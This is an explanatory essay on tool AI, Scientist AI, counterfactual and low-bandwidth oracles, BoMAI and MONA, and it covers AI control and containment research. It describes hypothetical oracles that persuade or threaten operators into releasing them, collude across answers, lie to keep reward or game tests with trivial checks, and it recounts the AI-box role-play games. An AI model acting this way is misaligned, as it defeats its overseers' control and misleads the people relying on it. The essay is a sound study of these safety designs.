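The machine in Minsky's thought experiment makes a plan and then carries it out. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building powerful AI without the second step. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of the research group where Yudkowsky worked, he complained that the group had neglected what he called tool AI, which displays options or information and leaves the acting to people.

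Holden Karnofsky's model for safe AI was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a part of his critique reposted by another LessWrong user, describes how Google Maps considers many routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. A route's score does not depend on whether the driver follows it, so the program has no incentive to trick anyone.

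Karnofsky expressed the difference between an agent and a tool as two short lists of instructions. The first instruction in both is to calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, based on a fixed set of data D. The second is for an agent to carry out A, but for a tool to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions also score well. Neither of the tool's instructions is to make P large.

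On this view, a tool AI needs no box because it would not act differently outside one. Karnofsky thought earlier writers had usually imagined a question-answering AI as an agent trapped in a box, which would do something other than answer questions if it got out. He also expected general AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all the software he knew either ran as a tool or could be run as one.

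He answered the objection that a planner needs data and that collecting data is a kind of action. The tool treats its data, D, as fixed, and if more data would help, it displays what it would collect and why. People could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once they had seen that this worked.

### From routes to cures

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that Karnofsky's proposal sounded safe mainly because it was written in English. Karnofsky had described the tool as a program that works out what the user wants, goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky called four parts of this "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: understanding the user's wishes, modelling the world, searching for plans without trying them all, and explaining the result.

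The search is harder than the sketch suggests. Anyone can check whether a sequence of turns solves a Rubik's cube, but according to Yudkowsky, it took people about 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and that no position needs more. They did this by developing original mathematics and writing new programs. A planner that beat them at such problems would have to do the same, so its programmers could no longer predict its behaviour by reading a short, fixed procedure, as programmers can with Shannon's chess program.

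An AI's plan can also be harder to explain than a route. A driver can judge a route because it is a line on a map of familiar things. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer, the user may be unable to follow the reasons. A laboratory could still make the protein and test it on cells, which is a better safeguard than Yudkowsky's example allows for. But a test reveals only the harms that appear during the test, and some plans, such as a reform of the banking system, are difficult to test on a small scale.

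Yudkowsky also doubted that software usually waits for approval. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and a computer reallocates memory without the user's. We notice the programs that display suggestions because we deal with them directly.

In a comment on Karnofsky's original post, he wrote that he didn't mean "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents.

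### Which scoring rule lets a bad cure win

In his reply, Yudkowsky borrows an example from a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Whether the AI chooses that answer depends on exactly what it scores. Suppose it can choose among four reports. The honest one recommends a drug and gives a 90 percent chance of a cure. The exaggerated one says the drug always works, so the patient takes it more regularly and the real chance rises to 95 percent. The soothing one says the disease has already gone, which delights the patient, who stays ill. The hopeless one is the prediction of certain death. If the scoring rule includes cost, the drug's price counts as 0.10.

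| What the AI scores | Honest | Exaggerated | Soothing | Hopeless | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the disease is gone, minus cost | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.00 | hopeless |
| Probability that the report gave to what then happens | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0 | almost 1 | hopeless |
| The patient's pleasure on reading it, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | soothing |
| Chance that the patient is alive and cured, minus cost | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | exaggerated |

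The honest report never gets the highest score. It scores 0.82 in the second row because it gave 90 percent to a cure and 10 percent to failure, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Statisticians would prefer a logarithmic score there, which rewards honest probabilities and sets no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong. That would rule out the exaggerated report, but the hopeless report would still score highest because it makes its own prediction come true.

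All four rules score a report by what happens after the patient reads it. Karnofsky's tool scores treatments instead, and a fixed routine then prints the figures for the best ones. The hopeless report can't win because it isn't one of the candidates. If P is badly chosen, for example as the chance that the disease is gone, a cheap poison could still top the list. But as long as the routine reports deaths, the printout would show that the patient dies, and the patient would reject the poison. So separating the scoring from the display gives people a chance to notice a bad objective, but doesn't correct it.

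The dispute is therefore about whether a fixed routine can explain a complicated plan. Karnofsky suggested a version of AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, that would print its policy and answer questions about it without trying to influence the reader. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's plans are only sequences of outputs, based on world models that might not contain anything we would recognise as a person or a house. He also doubted that an AI could explain a superhuman plan without working out which statements people would understand. Once the AI chooses its words by their predicted effect on the reader, some version of the table applies again.

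A summary must also leave out nearly all of a plan's effects. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, which the AI might not mention unless it knows that people value music. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such problems. He couldn't have followed a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen let him understand its advice. This is true, but the designers of a route planner already know that drivers care about time, distance and tolls, while nobody knows in advance which effects of an unfamiliar plan people would care about.

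A tool's advice has effects even if the tool doesn't account for them. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on, and can make it worse through Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 commuters can take either of two routes. One has a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the other has a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

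Now suppose a route planner finds a back street that joins the two routes in the middle and takes almost no time. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, so it is always faster than a wide one, and the planner correctly directs each driver to use both narrow roads. With all 4,000 drivers following this advice, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before. The advice is still the best available to each driver, because the old route would now take 85 minutes.

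### Plans that give the tool more power

Planning for a large goal raises a different problem. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagined a tool whose plans count as good only if they would succeed in practice. A plan to kill people one after another would score badly, because the users would stop following it after the first deaths. The plans that score well are those people would carry through to the end, which include both good plans and plans with a flaw that people would discover too late.

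In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong (2014) added that a good plan uses every available resource, including the AI itself. For almost any goal, he argued, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could have the same result by making people consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

Suppose a charity asks an AI tool for the best way to distribute mosquito nets. Hiring 20 more people would give the charity a 60 percent chance of meeting its target. Letting the AI place the orders, pay the suppliers and direct the drivers would give it an 85 percent chance. If the tool ranks plans by their chance of success, it will rank the AI-run plan first.

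One commenter objected that such a tool only reports which plans have high values of P and isn't trying to maximise P. This is a good objection to the word "want" in Armstrong's title. An AI with a goal of its own might conceal that one of its plans gives it control of the bank account and argue when the charity refuses, but a program that only ranks plans has no reason to do either. In reply to a similar objection, Armstrong wrote that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest one that turns it into an agent.

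Both points can be right, because the ranking matters only if somebody acts on it. The charity could easily have sensible reasons to accept, and the AI would then gain as much control as if it had wanted control. A rule against plans that expand the AI's access would help, but only when people recognise that a plan does this.

### Why people turn tools into agents

People may give a tool this power without any suggestion from it. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique said he did this routinely. He would write a program to answer a question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. Long experience had taught him how to keep such programs from making a mess, but they still surprised him.

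Gwern gives an economic reason for this. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the remaining steps come to dominate. Suppose an AI takes 90 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the check makes the process about 1.1 times as fast. If a better AI needs only one minute, removing the same check makes the process 11 times as fast. As the AI gets faster, keeping a person involved slows the process by a larger factor, even if the check still takes 10 minutes.

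The person may also come to contribute little. In "advanced chess", where players compete with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess suits machines unusually well, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A person who checks a medical plan may also be deciding what the plan should achieve.

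Gwern argues on technical grounds that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so it can match any tool and do better wherever acting helps. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Acting also helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to collect.

Suppose a drug becomes toxic at one of 1,024 possible doses, and each test shows whether a dose is toxic. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the possibilities every time and find the threshold in 10 tests. Someone who has to choose all the tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding it.

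This is a strong argument against tools that never choose anything. But one of Gwern's examples of a useful action is a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine more closely, which affects nothing outside the computer. Much of the benefit might come from such choices, or from a limited set of laboratory tests, which Karnofsky's proposal would allow, so the argument doesn't show that the most intelligent system has to control a bank account.

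The economic argument has held up better. The first general-purpose AI systems that millions of people used were chatbots, which mostly displayed text, much as Karnofsky had expected. But the two lists of instructions differ only in their second line, so programmers could turn the same model into an agent by attaching a scaffold, an ordinary program that runs the commands the model outputs and feeds the results back to it. By 2026 such agents were ordinary commercial products.

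Karnofsky wrote that a programmer who unleashes an AI as an agent to gain power is choosing "shortsighted greed" over conventional wisdom. Competition played a part, but most users of agents are probably more like the system administrator, who hands over one tedious task at a time.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led the most detailed recent attempt to build a powerful AI that isn't an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their system would be as intelligent as possible, with very little ability to affect the world and no goals.

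The design combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is true. The inference machine weights each theory by its prior plausibility multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. For a given set of data and starting assumptions, each question then has only one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. A real neural network would only approximate that probability, though more computing power should bring it closer.

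Today's language models learn largely by predicting what people write. Because people have goals, Bengio and colleagues worry that a model may pick up goals by imitating them. Gwern thought a similar danger was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the training data. It proposes recording most texts as claims rather than facts. If a company's brochure calls its drug safe, the data would record that the company wrote this, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe.

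Suppose the system starts by giving the drug a 50 percent chance of being safe. It estimates that the company would call the drug safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. After reading the brochure, it should put the chance at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent. A system that imitated the brochure would instead write more reassuring sentences about the drug.

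The second safeguard is a training rule called consequence invariance. Training may use only the fixed data and the starting assumptions, so nothing rewards the system for what happens after people read its answers. Developers can't even choose between two versions by comparing how each performed after release, but they may record what happened and add it to the data for a later system. None of the four rules in the table could serve as a training signal under this rule, though the system could still predict how a patient would react to each report. Consequence invariance is close to Karnofsky's fixed D, but it applies to how people produce the system as well as to how the system answers.

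### The safety argument and its gaps

A system with no reward for causing harm might still turn out dangerous by accident. The 2026 paper gives a bound on that risk:

probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping all possible systems by their training score and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one system in a billion were dangerous and training made such systems at most 1,000 times more common, the risk would be at most one in a million.

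Those figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. The paper argues that R is tiny because a serious plot would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards the plot. The first claim is plausible for plots of that kind, and the paper excludes harm from a single wrong answer. The second is harder to judge, because training can make dangerous systems more common without directly rewarding a plot, by favouring a useful ability, such as planning, that dangerous systems also tend to have.

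Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to show up in the system's explanations or produce a pattern of wrong answers that training penalises. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. A system might also detect when it is in training and answer accurately only then. Research at LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI, gives some reason to take this seriously. Researchers masked parts of language models' internal activity or added noise to it, and the models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar masking in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to detect that it is being trained.

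So far Scientist AI is mainly a design. The 2026 paper lists what the procedure for turning texts into claims must achieve but doesn't supply a finished one, so Yudkowsky would presumably still call that part magical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper on July 2, also proposed experiments to test its assumptions. Later that month, LawZero reported that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) calls LawZero "a humble non-profit", whereas the companies building agents are among the richest in the world.

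Scientist AI, like other tools, is easy to convert into an agent. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that someone could do this by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and repeatedly telling it the results. LawZero itself is working on agentic extensions, in which a separate scaffold would pursue a goal and propose actions, and the predictor would block the harmful ones.

The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts or answers with the odds if it does nothing. Suppose the risk is 1 percent if it does nothing and 2 percent if it answers. Answering raises the odds of harm from 1/99 to 2/98, which increases their natural logarithm by about 0.70. If the operators set the limit on this increase at 0.5, the system withholds the answer. The guardrail depends on the predictor recognising the harm, and the safety argument does not cover honest mistakes or the agents that people build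 on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

Those extra controls are needed partly because an agent can try more than once. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, a single harmful proposal will almost certainly fail. But if the scaffold keeps generating different versions, and the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through within 10,000 attempts is about 63 percent. This can happen without any intent to cause harm if the scaffold treats each refusal as an obstacle to its task, so the operators also need to limit how often it can try again.

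## Question-answering machines with no stake in the outside world

Scientist AI is meant to have no goals. In an older approach, researchers assume that a very capable machine may have goals, possibly bad ones, and try to make it useful anyway by letting it only answer questions. They call such a machine an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles in *Thinking inside the box* because giving a superintelligence safe goals had proved considerably harder than expected. They found that even this narrow approach raises serious difficulties.

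An oracle, a machine that can only print answers to questions, can affect the outside world without hands, a bank account or a network connection. People can ignore what it prints, but they consult it because they mean to act on what it tells them. If a doctor asks which drug to give and then gives it, the oracle has in effect chosen the drug. An oracle that scores its answers by what happens afterwards can choose an answer that leads the doctor to bring about the outcome it scores highly.

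Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, add that an oracle might bribe, threaten or charm people into releasing it, or give answers whose effects lead to its release much later. Because nobody knows how persuasive such a machine could be, they make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer gets the oracle released, that the oracle knows which one, and that release brings it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will then give that answer. They propose two designs that would prevent this, one that changes the reward and one that changes the list of possible answers.

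### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

With the design that changes the reward, the counterfactual oracle, chance decides whether anyone sees an answer. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of 0 and only then read what it wrote. Occasionally the system erases the answer unread, waits for the truth to come out, and automatically rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

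reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if people read it, F is the true value, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle gets the highest score on average by reporting the value it expects. One such rule is 100 minus the square of the error.

Suppose the question is how much profit a company will make. The company will earn 6 if nobody reads the forecast, but investors react to a published one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, publication changes the profit to 70 percent of what it would have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A published forecast of 6 therefore produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 produces 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so it makes itself exactly true. With a 1 percent chance of erasure, the rewards are:

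| Answer | Reward if people always read and score it | Score if erased | Expected reward for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast of 6 | 96.76 | 100 | 1.00 |
| A forecast of 10.5 | 100 | 79.75 | 0.80 |
| A message that gets the oracle released | the maximum possible | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary oracle does best by getting itself released or, if it can't, by forecasting 10.5. The counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting 6. Getting released doesn't increase its reward, which is already fixed at 0 by the time anyone reads the message. The 1 percent chance multiplies every score equally, so a much smaller chance would leave the ranking unchanged.

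A smaller chance of erasure would slow learning, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If it needs 1,000 of them and 1% of answers are erased, people have to ask about 100,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because publication changed the profits. For example, a perfectly trained network would forecast 20 for a company that earned 26 after the forecast was published. The network's only input was the company's identity, so it could not have modelled investors or tried to influence them. The experiment shows that the learning rule works, but it doesn't test whether a capable planner would try to influence its readers.

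The design suits questions that people can specify exactly and check automatically. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, the operators must try the treatment when the system erases the answer, or there will be no result to compare the answer with. The checking system must also be hard to manipulate, which is easier to achieve when the answer is a single number than when it is an essay. When an answer is erased, the operators can't put the same question to another oracle. If the original oracle expected them to do that, it would predict what happens after people read the replacement answer.

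Counterfactual oracles are particularly useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acts on them. Suppose an oracle forecasts 100 million dollars of flood damage, the city builds a barrier, and the damage is only 10 million. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would be penalized for this useful warning, and might score better with a forecast that left the city unprepared. A counterfactual oracle would not be penalized, because it forecasts the damage in a world where nobody reads the warning.

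But one time in a hundred, the city gets no warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the model the oracle uses to choose its answers, so real users always receive an answer. The drawback is that the operators have no real erasures to check the model's predictions about a world without the answer.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

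An investor who reads the forecast of 6 may reasonably complain that the company then earned 7.8. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. Once we read an answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false, so the answer may not describe what actually happens.

We could instead ask for a forecast that is still correct after people have read it. This company has only one such forecast, 10.5, but other questions have several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the answer. An answer of 10 percent keeps the investors away and makes the chance 10 percent, while an answer of 90 percent leads them to invest and makes it 90 percent. An answer of 80 percent would also come true, though only precariously.

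All three answers are accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't favor any of them. The answer the oracle gives helps determine what happens to the startup. An oracle with a hidden preference could choose answers that serve it for years without making a false prediction, and nobody would discover this by checking the oracle's record.

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, since that is why people ask. He wants to remove the oracle's choice of what to say by making it report a range, calculated by a rule its designers fix in advance. In his numerical example, the startup has a 40 percent chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. Announcing 40 percent would lower the chance to about 31 percent, announcing 31 percent would lower it to about 23 percent, and so on towards 10 percent. The oracle would then report "10 to 40 percent". This works if people's reaction to a range always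 falls among their reactions to the individual numbers in it.

A different rule includes every self-fulfilling answer and gives "10 to 90 percent", which treats the possibilities more evenly but gives the founder very little information. The designers still have to choose between the rules. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to answers it never gives, and nobody can check those predictions against events. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

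In 2025, Bengio and colleagues borrowed the counterfactual question for their Scientist AI project, asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the AI's output has no influence on the world. They warned that if this assumption contradicts the training data, any probability might count as correct. They also suggested running a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the answer would cause harm. In their 2026 design, a separate program chooses among self-fulfilling answers, using written criteria that people can inspect. This seems a sensible place to make the choice, but someone still has to decide which future the criteria should favour.

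### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle pick from a list that they have already judged safe. Choosing one of N answers conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is just under 10 bits for a list of 1,000. At the earlier rate of about 1 bit per character, that is as much information as ten characters of English, too little for a persuasive letter.

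The limit applies to each question separately. After 300 questions, the oracle could have sent about 3,000 bits, or a page of prose. The design therefore works only if the oracle optimizes only its reward for the current question, and the operators finalize that reward before asking the next one. Otherwise, the oracle might spread a dangerous message over many answers that each look harmless.

Using several oracles creates the same problem. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. This is safe if people can check and reward each half separately. If they can check only the complete answer, the oracles can gain by cooperating to send a 10-bit message, which nobody has judged safe.

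The best questions have answers that don't depend on what the oracle says. If a laboratory can test only one of 1,000 compounds against a bacterium, naming compound 417 doesn't change that compound's effect on the bacterium. Questions about the stock market are much less suitable. Suppose the oracle has to name which of 1,000 stocks will do best next week, and its reward is (1,000 − rank)/999, where the best performer has rank 1. Naming the 100th-best stock earns 0.90. But if investors trust the oracle, it can name an obscure company, and their purchases may make that company's stock the best performer.

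Ten bits are plenty for that, because a list limits what the oracle can say but not what people do in response.

Because people read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, it can help with questions that need human judgement. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest asking it which research project to fund, then funding both its choice and a project picked at random. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out, even if the comparison is subjective. A counterfactual oracle would struggle with this task, since people can't fund a project recommended in an answer they haven't read. But the low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a preset list of projects. It also can't write a useful page of new text, because people would have to approve every possible page in advance.

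### A room in which leaving ends the reward

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a system that can write longer answers for people to read immediately. "Myopic" means that it tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which is one session with a human operator.

The operator sits with the computer in a sealed room. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if the operator stays.

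In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. He types by blocking laser beams, so he never touches the computer. If air leaks into a vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. Cohen and colleagues still consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's. They also discuss whether he could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

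The walls limit what BoMAI can reach, and the rule about the door changes its incentives. Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI can earn 0.8 at each by being helpful, for a total of 8. It also has a plan to take over the world, but the plan requires persuading the operator to leave and do something outside. If he leaves after three steps, the episode ends and BoMAI can earn at most 3, even if the plan is certain to succeed.

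An ordinary box around the machine designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis would only make seizing computers riskier, so a more capable machine might still try. BoMAI has no incentive to seize computers, however capable it is, because anything it achieved outside the box would come too late to affect its reward. It would have that incentive if it could affect the outside world during the episode and the outside world could then affect its reward.

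### What the theorem assumes

BoMAI has to learn how its world works. It considers an enormous set of world models and plans with the one that is currently most probable. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. These episodes are more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from them, and they become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

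Their safety theorem concerns benign models. A model is benign if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's own actions in that episode caused. The theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(after some episode, every model BoMAI plans with is benign) = 1

The number β sets how heavily BoMAI penalises models for using memory, and a smaller β means a heavier penalty. The designers can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by making β small enough.

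Memory matters because the reward can be modelled either as the number the operator enters or as the number stored in a particular memory cell of the computer. The two models agree as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, but Cohen and colleagues point out that stored rewards can be altered. If BoMAI planned with the memory-cell model, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the cell.

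To predict what such a trick would achieve, a model has to simulate the outside world during the episode. A benign model can simulate only the room during the episode and compute everything else between episodes, which should take less memory. BoMAI therefore multiplies a model's starting weight by β for every memory cell it uses during an episode. If β is 0.9 and a model needs 100 extra cells, its weight falls by a factor of nearly 38,000.

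The theorem assumes that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The proof that BoMAI becomes as capable as its mentor also assumes that the mentor's behaviour is among the possibilities BoMAI considers.

The memory assumption is the most doubtful. For preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that had learned to control ten simulated environments, such as a lunar lander. Programs for larger environments generally used wider networks, from 20 units for an environment described by 2 numbers to 1,600 units for one described by 24. But the narrowest network, with 8 units, was used for an environment described by 3 numbers. A general trend is also much weaker than the theorem's requirement that no dangerous model is ever the smaller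 one.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't limit how long BoMAI takes to become safe. It could plan with a dangerous model for its first thousand episodes, or its first million. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would discover very early that opening the door ends the reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for a system that starts out knowing nothing and never sees beyond the room, but much less so for a language model, which has learned about the outside world from its training text before its first episode begins.

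Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result and calls the system "not practical". BoMAI is useful as a mathematical example of a very capable agent that eventually has no reason to seek power outside its box.

### Answers that please the operator

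Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that its answers need to be correct only as far as the operator can detect errors. Existing language models have a milder version of the problem. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and note that some training methods directly reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

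Because opening the door ends the episode, BoMAI can sometimes earn more reward by giving a false answer. One reader of the BoMAI paper gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. Suppose he does, and the episode has ten steps worth up to 1 each. If BoMAI says yes, he gives it 1 and rushes out, so it earns only 1. If it says no and keeps him happy, it can earn 10. Having the operator give a single reward for the whole episode before he leaves could reduce this incentive, but he would still have to judge the answer before a doctor had examined him.

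The counterfactual oracle handles this question better. It would predict how likely the patient is to die if nobody reads its answer, and a high probability is a good reason to go to hospital. But to train it, the operators would have to withhold the answers for some real patients and record what happened to them, which a hospital might well refuse to allow.

Another objection is that BoMAI won't solve any problem that is harder than manipulating its operator. If it can get the maximum reward through flattery or a bogus argument, it gains nothing more by finding a cure for cancer. A second person could watch the conversation, with no power except to end the episode. How well that would work depends on how easily a clever machine can persuade people, which researchers have tried to study with role-plays.

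Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception dangerous in this setting, so they think people could overcome it by trial and error. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the operators learn from it and judge the next one better. They can also ask BoMAI for the strongest argument against its own proposal. But BoMAI would choose that argument to convince them too, so the operators would need to hear the objections to it, and then the objections to those. With three objections to every argument, following the dispute through five rounds takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 more episodes.

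Testing a proposal in a laboratory is a better check when possible, but the proposal then affects the outside world. The theorem guarantees only that BoMAI eventually stops choosing answers for the sake of those effects, not that the effects will be good. For example, BoMAI might give an operator a harmful political idea merely because he enjoys hearing it, and he might leave the room with it.

Cohen and colleagues worry more about threats than about deception. BoMAI might demand a high reward and threaten to cause damage outside if the operator refuses. They argue that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This is a good answer if he understands the situation, but he may not realise which of his actions would carry out the threat.

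### Would a trained network care only about its reward?

All three designs specify a reward and assume that the machine tries to maximise exactly that reward. BoMAI does so by definition, because its algorithm searches for the actions with the highest expected reward in the current episode. Like the chess engine developed on rigged computers, a trained neural network may instead have a habit or goal that happened to accompany high scores in training.

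Suppose a network trained as a counterfactual oracle has acquired the goal of being released. It might give honest forecasts for years and then print a message that it expects to set it free. Withholding the reward wouldn't deter it, because it isn't trying to get the reward. If the chance of erasure is 1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that people will read the message before training can penalise it. A network trained in BoMAI's room might come to value reward in later episodes as well as the current one. Nobody has shown that either network would develop such a goal, but the arguments for these designs don't rule it out.

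A short list of allowed answers gives some protection even then, because it limits what the network can output whatever its goal is. But the operators would have to worry about messages spread across many answers, since they could no longer assume that the network's goal concerns only one question at a time.

Bengio and colleagues see their 2026 design as a successor to this work. Earlier researchers mostly tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio's group wants to train the system inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. They call the result "disinterested", meaning it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. It also keeps no memory between questions, which should make long-term plots harder.

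Like Scientist AI, BoMAI's room and the full-scale counterfactual oracle apparently exist only as designs. *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes the closest practical method, which shortens the agent's horizon in training from BoMAI's full episode to a single step. At each step, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the agent's future prospects.

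Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The program has a 70 percent chance of passing if the tests are thorough and a 100 percent chance if they are trivial. If developers train the agent on the final result, they reward it for writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends on how the overseer judges them at that point. If thorough tests earn 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the agent learns to write thorough tests, because the easier pass later doesn't count towards the reward for that step.

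Like BoMAI, an agent trained with MONA can still learn to please its judge, in this case by writing tests that merely look thorough. *MONA* treats this as the easier problem because the overseer has to examine only one step instead of a long strategy. But the method changes what training rewards and has no equivalent of BoMAI's sealed room, so the agent can still run commands on any computer its developers have connected it to.

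## The role-play in which a person guards the box

Almost every oracle design has a person read the answers. In 2002, Yudkowsky began playing a game to test whether an AI could talk that person into letting it out. He played an AI in a sealed computer, and somebody else played the gatekeeper, who could release it. They typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. To win, the gatekeeper had to keep the AI in the computer.

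The game grew out of an argument Yudkowsky kept having. People told him that they could always refuse to let the AI out, and that they couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to change that. He offered to pay $10 to anyone who played and kept refusing. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced on a mailing list that two people had played.

### The rules

Those first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing "You are out" doesn't count. The AI character can promise anything within the story, but the person playing it can't offer or threaten anything real.

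The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but doesn't have to be reasonable. He can refuse without giving a reason or drop out of character, and he has the final say in any dispute about the rules. But he can't consult a committee, and he can't check what the AI tells him, because the AI player makes up the result of every test. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.

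Neither player may reveal more than the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing they couldn't be persuaded to let the AI out.

### Who won

Yudkowsky won the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, and the second, against David McFadzean that July. The second took about four hours, since the AI may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. He later played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won one, lost the next two and stopped playing. He therefore won three games out of five, a less impressive record than the two wins that people usually mention.

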